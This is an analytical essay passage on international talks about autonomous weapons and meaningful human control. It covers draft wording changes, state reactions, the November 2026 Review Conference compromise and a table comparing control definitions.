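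Turkey's understanding of the rule on self-modification could matter more. Turkey said the rule does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation can affect what a patrolling drone attacks, and self-protection could mean dodging a missile or shooting at whoever fired it. If a commander implicitly authorises both, the drone may select targets that the commander never considered.

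According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states should instead ensure that people can understand the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is similar, because it accepts a person who is "in a position to understand". A readable manual would meet this standard even if nobody read it.

The Chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and acquisition because some delegations would not accept "shall", which suggests a treaty, and "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal. The Red Cross had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for the text to again limit targets to objects that are military by nature. The Chair mentioned neither among his changes.

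He kept a paragraph that mattered to many delegations, although others objected that its terms had no agreed meaning in IHL, and added an explanation of what the terms required. In the July draft, that part of the text called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. These demands apply to components more directly than anything else in the text, and the Red Cross considers predictable and reliable critical functions essential to meaningful human control.

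Reactions to the result depended on what people compared it with. Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the text did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 was harsher, reporting in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that wording on human control and protection had dropped out after three years of talks.

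The harsh verdict is partly right, because the standard's name and some of its limits became weaker between December and September. But the states, including Russia, China and the United States, also reached their first consensus on a requirement of control together with measures for carrying it out.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report left the next step to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. Many governments wanted the conference to start negotiations on a binding treaty. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* describes a joint statement by 42 states, including 14 NATO members, that the draft elements were ready for negotiations. Britain did not sign the statement. At the September preparatory meeting, it had asked for a new mandate that could win broad support.

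Russia said human control was important for complying with international humanitarian law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Austria warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The legal news site JURIST reports that the consensus rule let opponents, including the United States and Russia, block the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

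The compromise gives the Group of Governmental Experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. States will decide only after it is drafted whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

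Both assessments are reasonable. Drafting an instrument is a more definite task than formulating elements for one, and the control measures give the Group something to work from. But the Group can reopen the wording, and the same states can block a binding protocol in 2028. Delegations that don't know whether the text will be legally binding may also accept stronger language on control than they would in a treaty, then insist that it remain voluntary.

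### The definitions side by side

None of these definitions sets a minimum causal contribution for the operator, and they are weakest on coverage of components. Several require tests or reviews of the whole weapon, but none clearly requires both a controller for every critical component and someone who understands how the current settings combine. The last row describes the December draft and includes changes made by September 2026 where they affect the answer.

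| Definition | Closeness in time | Causal contribution | Understanding | Coverage of components | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Yes: timely judgement and possible intervention | A human judges and acts | Yes: aim, technology and context | Partly: predictable, reliable technology | Yes |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No | A conscious decision to use the weapon | Yes: target, weapon and context | Partly: design and testing | A reason for the definition, not a separate condition |
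| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Yes by default, with agreed exceptions | Human choice by default | Implied by the role of fail-safe actor | No | Yes |
| Red Cross | Partly: supervision, intervention and time limits | People set limits and can intervene | Yes: predictable and explainable effects | Partly: reliable critical functions | Mainly through existing law |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No fixed interval | "Appropriate" judgement | Yes: training and clear interfaces | Partly: testing, repeated after changes | Users must act with care and follow the law |
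| Britain | No: limits set beforehand may be enough | "Involvement" | Yes, as a separate principle | Partly: control throughout the system's life | Yes |
| NATO | No, but people can disengage the system | Not specified | Yes: explainability | Partly: reliability and traceability | Yes |
| Geneva text | No: self-deactivation may replace intervention | People assess the law and set limits | Weaker by September: people "can" understand | Partly: review of changes to critical functions | Yes |
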